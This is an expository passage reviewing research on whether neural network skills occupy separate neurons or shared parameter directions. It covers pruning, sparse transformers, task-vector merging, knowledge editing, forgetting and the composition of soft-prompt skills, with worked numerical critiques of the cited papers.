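If each skill had its own neurons, one could keep one skill and remove the rest by deleting the other skills' neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using small networks that learned eight parity tasks. Each input had 18 bits and six switches. Each switch selected three of the bits, and the network had to give the parity of all the selected bits. Six tasks used one switch each, task A used the first three switches together, and task B used the last three.

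The researchers tried to keep task A and remove task B. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on A, and deleted the least important neurons first. Performance on A soon dropped, but 1,000 more training steps on A could restore it. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the mechanism for A must have survived. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing A, brief training often partly restored B as well.

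The result depended strongly on the random seed. In some networks, the same procedure removed B completely. A shortage of dimensions cannot explain this difference, because the shortage is the same in networks of the same size with the same tasks.

Extra training can make a skill easier to isolate. The researchers trained the networks on A with a penalty called group lasso, which adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. This penalty favours using fewer neurons. For example, two neurons with weight vectors of length 1 have a penalty of 2, while one neuron with a vector of length √2 has the same sum of squared weights but a penalty of about 1.41. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could remove more neurons without harming A, and they could no longer recover B. But this training included only A, so the result does not show that the network could have kept both skills in separate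 neurons.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. The loss rose quickly as they deleted neurons, but further training on Python restored much of the performance. After a moderate amount of this training, models that had lost random neurons did about as well as models that had lost the neurons with the lowest estimated importance for Python. The model therefore does not seem to have a distinct set of Python neurons, though a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better. The team did not test the pruned models' other skills, so the experiment does not show which of them share neurons with Python.

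### Spread-out skills with dimensions to spare

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark point out that ordinary training does not favor keeping a computation in a particular set of neurons. Skills can therefore end up spread across shared weights even if there is enough room to separate them, so entangled skills are not necessarily evidence that a network is short of room.

Suppose one layer has to pass two numbers, a and b, to the next, and each number serves a different skill. The layer could use one dimension for a and another for b, or it could pass on a + b and a − b. In the second case, the next layer can recover a as half the sum of the two values and b as half their difference. Both solutions give the same output, so the task loss does not favour either. This freedom exists wherever a network passes values between layers without a nonlinear step.

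In the mixed solution, deleting either value damages both skills, even though two dimensions are enough to carry two numbers. The skills don't interfere, because the next layer reads a with the weights (½, ½) and b with (½, −½), which are at right angles. Pruning tests whether skills use separate neurons, not whether their task vectors overlap.

Skills can also overlap in a network with many more parameters than tasks. For *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Yongzhong Xu trained small transformers on two or three arithmetic tasks modulo 97, where each answer is the remainder after division by 97. The tasks were adding two numbers, multiplying them, and adding their squares. The networks had about 300,000 parameters. They first memorized their training examples and only much later learned to solve new ones, a pattern known as grokking. With weight decay, every network eventually learned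 all its tasks.

Xu recorded the weights throughout training and calculated the main directions in which they moved. In the networks with three tasks, movement along the first three to eight directions was enough to reach more than 90% accuracy on every task. The networks with two tasks needed five to ten directions. Xu concludes that the solutions share a small subspace "without destructive interference".

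The good performance on all tasks is evidence against destructive interference, but the small number of directions is only weak evidence of sharing. However many tasks a network learns, the total change in its weights is a single vector, so one direction from the starting weights to the final ones is enough to reproduce any trained network exactly. Xu's method needs several directions because it selects those that best describe the whole path of training, so their number shows how simple that path was, not how many dimensions each skill uses.

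The gradients are more direct evidence. With the strongest weight decay, the gradients of addition and multiplication overlapped by 0.24 to 0.38, whereas random directions in 300,000 dimensions would typically overlap by about 0.002. With half as much weight decay, the overlap ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. Xu suggests that the tasks compete for capacity at this lower setting. However, two tasks are too few to exhaust 300,000 parameter dimensions, so overlap, including negative overlap, can evidently arise for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions.

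The solutions also depended on weights throughout the network. Accuracy fell to chance when Xu undid the smaller half of the weight changes, which made up only 0.7% of the total squared change. Accuracy also fell to chance when all the changes were made 5% larger or smaller, so a solution spread across many weights can be fragile as well as hard to isolate.

### Training a network to keep skills apart

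If skills become entangled because nothing separates them, training that favours separation should help. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. They gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then have only a few connections.

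They compared the sparse models with ordinary dense ones on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with everything else fixed at its average activation. At the same overall loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model.

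The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. Two neurons detected an opening mark and its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the text. The parts of this circuit had only 41 connections in total, so few other computations could have used them. Across the tasks, removing only the circuits severely harmed performance.

The researchers also used a circuit for counting brackets to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should weaken the signal. As predicted, the full model often failed to close long nested lists correctly, which is good evidence that the circuit describes what the model does. But small circuits are not always accurate. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which some circuits from sparse models were easy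 to interpret but did not match the model's computation.

The amount of room also seems to matter. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the networks but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both the overall loss and the size of the circuits fell. These larger networks had fewer connections per neuron, which probably makes it easier to keep skills apart. The comparison with dense models matched the models by loss and not by size, so the dense model's circuits could be larger because it had less room or because nothing in its training favoured small ones.

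Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Some of the extra computation comes from inefficient training methods and from hardware that handles sparse weights poorly, so the ratio does not measure how much a network gains by letting skills overlap. In the sparse models, the circuits for more complex tasks still often spread a concept over several neurons that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful in itself, or that the networks may still be too narrow.

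## What happens when skills are added, edited or merged

If skills share directions in parameter space, changing a trained model to improve one skill should also change others. Researchers test this when they add up the results of separate fine-tuning runs, correct single facts or teach a model new tasks. They often find interference. But most of these experiments use no more than a few dozen tasks and models with many millions of weights, so the interference doesn't necessarily come from a shortage of dimensions.

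### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning vectors

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on fine-tuning vectors can add and remove skills. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, separately on eight tasks, such as recognizing cars, handwritten digits or types of land in satellite photos. Then they added the fine-tuning vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on to the original weights:

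θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

The scaling factor λ was chosen using held-out examples. Models that combined two vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. The best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%.

Subtracting a skill's vector from a model's weights largely removes that skill. In the largest CLIP model tested, this lowered average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting random vectors with the same size in each layer lowered accuracy on the targeted tasks only to 60.9%, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

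Ordinary fine-tuning, which amounts to adding the vector, lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.6%, about the same drop as subtracting it caused. In the Geometry model with cross-entropy loss, opposite moves have opposite effects on a skill, so either adding or subtracting the vector should have helped. With squared loss, a skill already at its target gets worse whichever way it moves, and the damage grows with the square of the overlap. Small overlaps therefore do little harm to well-learned skills.

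The eight fine-tuning vectors were nearly orthogonal. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that this is why they can be added with little interference. The largest overlaps were between related tasks, such as the two that use satellite photos.

### What a near-zero overlap can hide

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal, so a small overlap is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained two versions of the language model Qwen3-8B on easier and harder tasks that involve operating simulated apps. Their fine-tuning vectors overlapped by 0.06 to 0.10, whereas random directions in eight billion dimensions would typically overlap by about 0.00001. The training used LoRA adapters, which restrict how the weights can change, but random adapters of the same shape also overlapped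 much less than the trained ones. The two versions had evidently learned something in common, and their overlap grew during training.

A small overlap can also result from larger positive and negative overlaps that cancel. Suppose fine-tuning on one task strengthens two connections by 1 each, while fine-tuning on another strengthens the first by 1 and weakens the second by 1. The fine-tuning vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. But their sum is (2, 0), so merging strengthens the first connection by twice as much as either task needs and leaves the second unchanged.

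Merging does no harm in the Geometry model, because the first skill's level depends on the sum of the two connections, which is 2 before and after merging. But a real task may need each connection separately. For example, if the first connection helps a model recognize the digit 3 and the second helps it recognize 8, the merged model has lost what the first task taught it about 8s.

*Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) examines fine-tuning vectors layer by layer, using singular value decomposition to split the change to each layer's weight matrix into parts. Each part maps one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output. The paper's interference score measures how much the input and output directions of different tasks overlap, weighted by the strength of each part.

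Most of a skill depends on a few of these parts. Keeping only the strongest 3% for each of 20 tasks lowered the average accuracy of a small CLIP model by just 1.5%. The other 97% contribute little to the skills but still count towards the overlap across all weights. If two fine-tuning vectors each had a tenth of their squared length along one common direction and the rest along unrelated ones, their total overlap would be only 0.1, even though they would coincide completely in the common direction.

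McClendon lists this as a limitation and notes that *No Task Left Behind* (2025) found only a weak relationship between total overlap and the benefit of merging. But in experiments with another merging method, AWD, increasing the total overlap while keeping each model's own performance fixed made the merged model collapse.

### Merging more models

Merged models usually get worse as they combine more tasks. *BYOM* (2023) reports rapid declines for four merging methods and finds interference even between similar tasks. Gargiulo and colleagues measured the decline for merges of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks, comparing simple addition with a method that first makes the tasks' directions orthogonal.

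With 20 tasks, this method keeps the strongest twentieth of each task's parts in every layer, so that the parts from all tasks fit into the layer's dimensions. It then changes the parts' directions as little as possible to put them at right angles to each other, and adds the parts up. The table gives the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models.

| CLIP model and merging method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
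|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B/32), simple addition | 76.6 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Small (ViT-B/32), orthogonal directions | 92.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 |
| Large (ViT-L/14), simple addition | 88.7 | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| Large (ViT-L/14), orthogonal directions | 97.0 | 94.4 | 92.5 |

For 20 tasks in the large model, the better method reduces the loss from 21.9% to 7.5% with the same tasks and the same number of weights. About two thirds of the damage therefore came from the way the vectors were added rather than from a lack of room. Both steps of the method contribute. For eight tasks in the small model, making the directions orthogonal alone raised the score from 76.5% to 82.6%, while discarding parts alone lowered it to 75.2%.

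The large model loses less accuracy, as one would expect if extra dimensions reduce interference. But it also had less to lose, because it gained less from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it already reached 68% of the fine-tuned accuracy on the eight tasks, compared with 54% for the small model.

Some of the interference arises because a merged model applies the changes for every task to every input. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this as a limitation and explores models that select the relevant directions for each input. When Gargiulo and colleagues specified the task and applied only the strongest parts of its changes, the model kept more than 99% of the fine-tuned accuracy for 8, 14 and 20 tasks. Storing these parts for all tasks alongside the original model roughly doubled the total storage.

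*Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* tries to separate the tasks in a larger space before merging them. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, converts the fine-tuning vectors for selected layers into sparse codes. The method merges these codes, handling shared entries differently from task-specific ones, and converts the result back into ordinary weights. When merging four tasks in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did 2.78% better than the strongest alternative.

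The final model has no more weights than before, and four vectors easily fit at right angles in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions. So if the improvement comes from separating tasks, other methods left avoidable interference even though the model had enough dimensions. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) similarly argues that current ways of combining fine-tuning vectors fall short of their potential.

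Joint training is a better test of capacity because it optimizes the weights for all the tasks at once. McClendon compared it with merging for the two versions of Qwen3-8B. The original model completed 6.6% of 168 test tasks, while the separately trained, merged and jointly trained models completed 12% to 16%, with no statistically significant differences among them. Merging seems to have reduced performance only slightly, if at all, but with so few tasks the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

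### An argued limit on merging

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, argue that there is an upper limit to how many models one can usefully merge. In their experiments, two leading methods stopped improving after about four to six models. Their main proof treats the changes to each model's weights as random numbers that follow a bell curve. It assumes that every model's changes have the same variance, σ², and that every pair of models has the same correlation, ρ. If one averages n models, the merged change has variance

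σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As the number of models n grows, the variance falls towards σ²ρ, and each additional model lowers it by less. Wang and colleagues conclude that if each model has to lower the variance by at least Δ, n can be at most σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, that allows 90 models. But their variance formula implies a limit of 10, because the tenth model lowers the variance by 0.01 and later models lower it by less.

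The number of parameters does not appear in this limit, so it isn't evidence that the parameters have run out. Lower variance is also not necessarily better. If the correlation is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero because averaging has brought the model almost back to its original weights. Each skill receives only 1/n of its fine-tuning vector, so the model would lose its new skills even if their vectors were at right angles.

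A second argument uses Gaussian width, a measure of the size of a region in parameter space. In the paper's formula, the width grows with the square root of a sum. Each merged model contributes a term 1/λ to the sum, where λ is the curvature of the loss in the direction that the model adds. Wang and colleagues conclude that each model must add less width than the one before. That holds if the terms are equal, but Wang and colleagues also say that later models add directions with lower curvature, which makes the terms larger. For example, if the curvatures are 1, 1/3 and 1/5, the sums are 1, 4 and 9. Their square roots are 1, 2 and 3, so the width grows by the same amount each time.

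In the experiments, accuracy mostly levelled off as more models were combined, rather than collapsing. With GENOME, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 11.8% for two models to 15.8% for four, and was still 15.4% for ten. With Model Swarms, accuracy on a test of recognizing emotions in dialogue was highest with all ten models. Most differences beyond four models were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. A plateau is unsurprising if the tests stay the same, because a model trained on unrelated material can do little to improve the scores.

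Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, prove a bound that does not get worse as the number of tasks grows. They assume that each fine-tuning vector has a squared length of at most C, that no two overlap by more than ε, and that the merged change is a weighted average of the vectors. On any task, the merged model's loss then exceeds that of the model fine-tuned on that task by at most

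L × C × (1 + ε)

where L measures how sharply the loss curves around the fine-tuned weights.

By the same reasoning, the original model, before any fine-tuning, has a loss at most L × C/2 above the fine-tuned model's. The guarantee for merging is therefore weaker than the guarantee for leaving the original model unchanged, so it does not show that a model can absorb any number of skills. Zeng and colleagues also show that overlap can help when an existing fine-tuning vector points in nearly the same direction as the one a new task would need. The existing vector can then improve the model on the new task without further training.

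### Directions that many models share

If many fine-tuned models use the same few directions, their skills seem likely to interfere with each other. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, looked for such directions in more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, 500 vision models and 50 versions of Llama. For each architecture, they subtracted the average weights and calculated the main directions in which the models' weights differed. A few directions captured most of the variation in each layer.

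The shared directions are in a layer's input or output, so counting them does not give the number of parameter dimensions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. If all models share the same 16 input directions but can combine them with any outputs, each model has 16 × 4,096, or 65,536, adjustable numbers in that layer. If they also share 16 output directions, each model has only 16 × 16, or 256. The changes made by 500 models would then have to overlap, but the Welch bound allows the largest overlap to be as small as about 0.04.

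Crowding probably doesn't explain the shared directions. Each fine-tuned model has its own copy of the weights, so its skills didn't have to share space with those of the other 499. The shared directions must come from something the models have in common, such as their architecture, their training method, the structure of their data or, for many of them, the same starting weights. Kaushik and colleagues leave the cause open. Their theorem describes when one can reliably estimate a shared subspace from a sample of models, but does not prove that trained networks have one.

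Some of the common structure appears to be useful, because models could learn new tasks efficiently within the subspace the researchers had found. The directions outside it may still matter, as the smaller weight changes did in Xu's arithmetic networks, so a subspace that captures most of the variation in weights does not necessarily capture most of the skills.

Shared directions could cause problems if someone merged all 500 models into one. Merging may reinforce what the models have in common if they use these directions for the same purpose, but the changes may cancel if they use them for different purposes. Testing one task after adding another task's changes would distinguish these cases, while measuring the amount of variation along the directions does not.

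### Editing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing changes a language model much less than fine-tuning does, for example by correcting a single fact. Common methods work well for one edit, but dozens or hundreds of edits in a row can make a model unusable. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) attribute this to overlap between the model's representations of different facts.

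The editing methods they analyze treat a weight matrix W as a memory. When the model reads about a subject, an earlier step produces a list of activations k, called the key, and the matrix turns it into a value, Wk, that carries information about the subject. An edit changes the matrix so that one key, kₑ, produces a new value, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible. For any other key kⱼ, the value then changes by

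p × (new value for kₑ − old value for kₑ)

where

p = (kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The matrix C describes how the activations vary across many subjects. Dividing by C, a step called whitening, corrects for directions along which all keys vary strongly. If two keys are at right angles after whitening, p is 0 and editing the value of one does not affect the value of the other. If p is 0.02, the other value shifts by 2% of the edit.

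Hu and colleagues say that this interference accumulates linearly with the number of edits, but that happens only in the worst case, when all the shifts point in the same direction. If 100 edits each shift a value by 2% of the size of one edit, the total shift in that case is twice the size of one edit. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about 20% of one edit. The values of p that Hu and colleagues measured averaged close to zero, which should allow some cancellation.

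Hu and colleagues compared the keys of 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 13B, and found overlaps in every layer. In the first layer, the overlap p between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was above 0.95 in four models, and "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had very high values. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the related meanings of the names in each pair. The shared endings of the names may also contribute, because editing methods usually take the key from the subject's last token, and the first layer may have little information about the tokens before it.

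Larger models in the same family usually had less overlap between keys. Hu and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to zero and a few are far from it. Kurtosis doesn't measure the size of the overlaps, since doubling them all would leave it unchanged, but their plots also show the overlaps clustering closer to zero in larger models. This trend could arise without any better organization of knowledge, because even random vectors would overlap less in the larger models' wider layers.

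The overlap here is between activations, but it leads to interference when someone changes the weights. The width of the layer therefore limits how many keys can avoid overlapping. In GPT-2 small, each layer that produces these keys has 3,072 neurons, so at most 3,072 keys can be at right angles to one another. The weight matrix that takes them as input has 768 times that many weights, so edits can start to interfere long before there are as many facts as parameters.

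Overlap also does less damage when edits are made together. The standard formula protects the original knowledge but doesn't account for earlier edits. Solving for all the edits at once can give every edited subject exactly the right value, even if their keys overlap, as long as the keys are linearly independent. The same condition allows overlapping skills to reach their targets in the Geometry model. Some of the failure after many edits therefore comes from making them one by one. Editing them together can still damage the original facts, because the combined change to the matrix also acts on their keys.

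### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can make it worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. Ilharco and colleagues measured this in three CLIP models. After fine-tuning on one of the eight tasks, ImageNet accuracy fell on average from 63.4% to 48.2% in ViT-B/32, from 68.3% to 58.3% in ViT-B/16 and from 75.5% to 72.6% in ViT-L/14.

The largest model forgot the least, which fits the idea that more dimensions reduce interference. But ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of weights and differ mainly in how finely they divide an image. One lost 15 points and the other 10, so something besides the number of dimensions must also matter. The interference equation from the Geometry model gives another reason for forgetting. Fine-tuning on a single task sets the frequency of every other skill to zero, so when the new task weakens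 an old skill, no training signal restores it, however many dimensions are available.

Ilharco and colleagues found that the learning rate used in fine-tuning also matters. Higher rates, which mean larger training steps, reduced the accuracy of merged models more than that of the separate fine-tuned models. A rate that seems acceptable in tests of the new task alone can therefore do more damage after merging. Lower rates worked better for both kinds of model, with the same number of weights.

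A lower score can also exaggerate how much a model has forgotten. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of written descriptions. If fine-tuning shifts the image representations, they may no longer line up with the descriptions, even if images of different objects are still easy to tell apart. A language model can learn, for example, to answer every question with a single word, and then fail a test that asks for an explanation. Fitting a new classifier to the image representations, or giving the language model a few examples of the required format, would help show whether the skill itself was lost.

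### Conflicts in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks at once, each described in words. The model is trained regularly on all of them, but their gradients can still conflict. Developers have tried to prevent this by giving tasks their own neurons or experts. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tasks still share many parameters under these methods and continue to interfere with each other.

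The paper also finds that certain groups of parameters are consistently active together. It interprets these groups as a small set of orthogonal basic abilities, which tasks combine in different proportions. Its method, BADIT, divides a model's weights into low-rank blocks that represent such abilities and keeps the blocks orthogonal during training. On SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks, BADIT outperformed the best earlier methods by an average of 2.68 ROUGE points across six models. ROUGE measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

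If this interpretation is right, tasks can overlap even though the abilities behind them do not. Suppose a model has two orthogonal abilities. One task uses only the first, another uses only the second, and a third combines them with weights 0.6 and 0.8. The third task overlaps with the first task by 0.6 and with the second by 0.8. The model has more tasks than abilities, but it does not need more abilities than parameter dimensions.

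The evidence for basic abilities is indirect. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* presents them as an analogy suggested by the groups of parameters. BADIT also changes several things at once, including which parts of the weights it trains, so its higher scores do not show how much orthogonality alone contributes. They do suggest that some of the conflict was avoidable without a larger model.

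### Skills that clash without sharing trained weights

Two skills can also fail when used together even if neither has changed the model's weights. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies skills that each consist of 20 trained vectors placed in front of a frozen model's input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, each skill has about 18,000 parameters of its own, and training one skill doesn't change the parameters of any other.

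In one set of tests, the skills transform strings of digits. One skill moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps each pair of neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. Seven models were tested, some of which edited short records instead of digits. When they applied two skills in separate calls, using the first call's output as the second's input, each model's average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. When both skills were in the same prompt, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. The separate calls had the advantage of extra computation and a written intermediate result.

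This failure may come from skills interfering in activation space while the model processes the prompt, since they all pass through the same frozen network. It can't come from training one skill and damaging another's weights in the process. Tests of the model's internal activations did not identify a common cause.

Position partly explains why skills fail when combined. In ordinary training, a skill's vectors always appear at a similar distance from the input. When the researchers left an empty gap of 20 positions between the vectors and the input, 63 of 66 digit skills almost stopped working, although no other skill was present. Retraining with random or neutral material in the gap made the skills much more robust to such insertions, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the median accuracy for pairs of retrained skills was still 0.3%.

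The researchers then replaced the second skill with random vectors, matching it in number and length. In the two smaller Qwen models, the first skill usually kept its effect next to the random vectors but lost it next to the trained skill. Position and length therefore could not fully explain the failure for 25 of 27 pairs in the smallest model. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-1B, the result was less clear because the random vectors often disrupted the first skill too.

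Training can make two skills work together, but the benefit often doesn't carry over to other versions of the same skills. In the two smaller Qwen models, the researchers retrained each skill next to frozen copies of others, and median accuracy on these combinations reached 98.0% and 95.3%. When they replaced the partners with separately trained sets of vectors for the same skills, each at least 90% accurate alone, median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

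Repairing a combination can also damage the original skill, even though the rest of the model stays frozen. Adding eight examples of the original task to each pair's training data helped preserve the original skill. In one experiment with 256 combined examples per pair, the repaired skills reached an average accuracy of 90.4% on the combinations used in training, but only 10.4% on combinations whose first skill had not been in their training.
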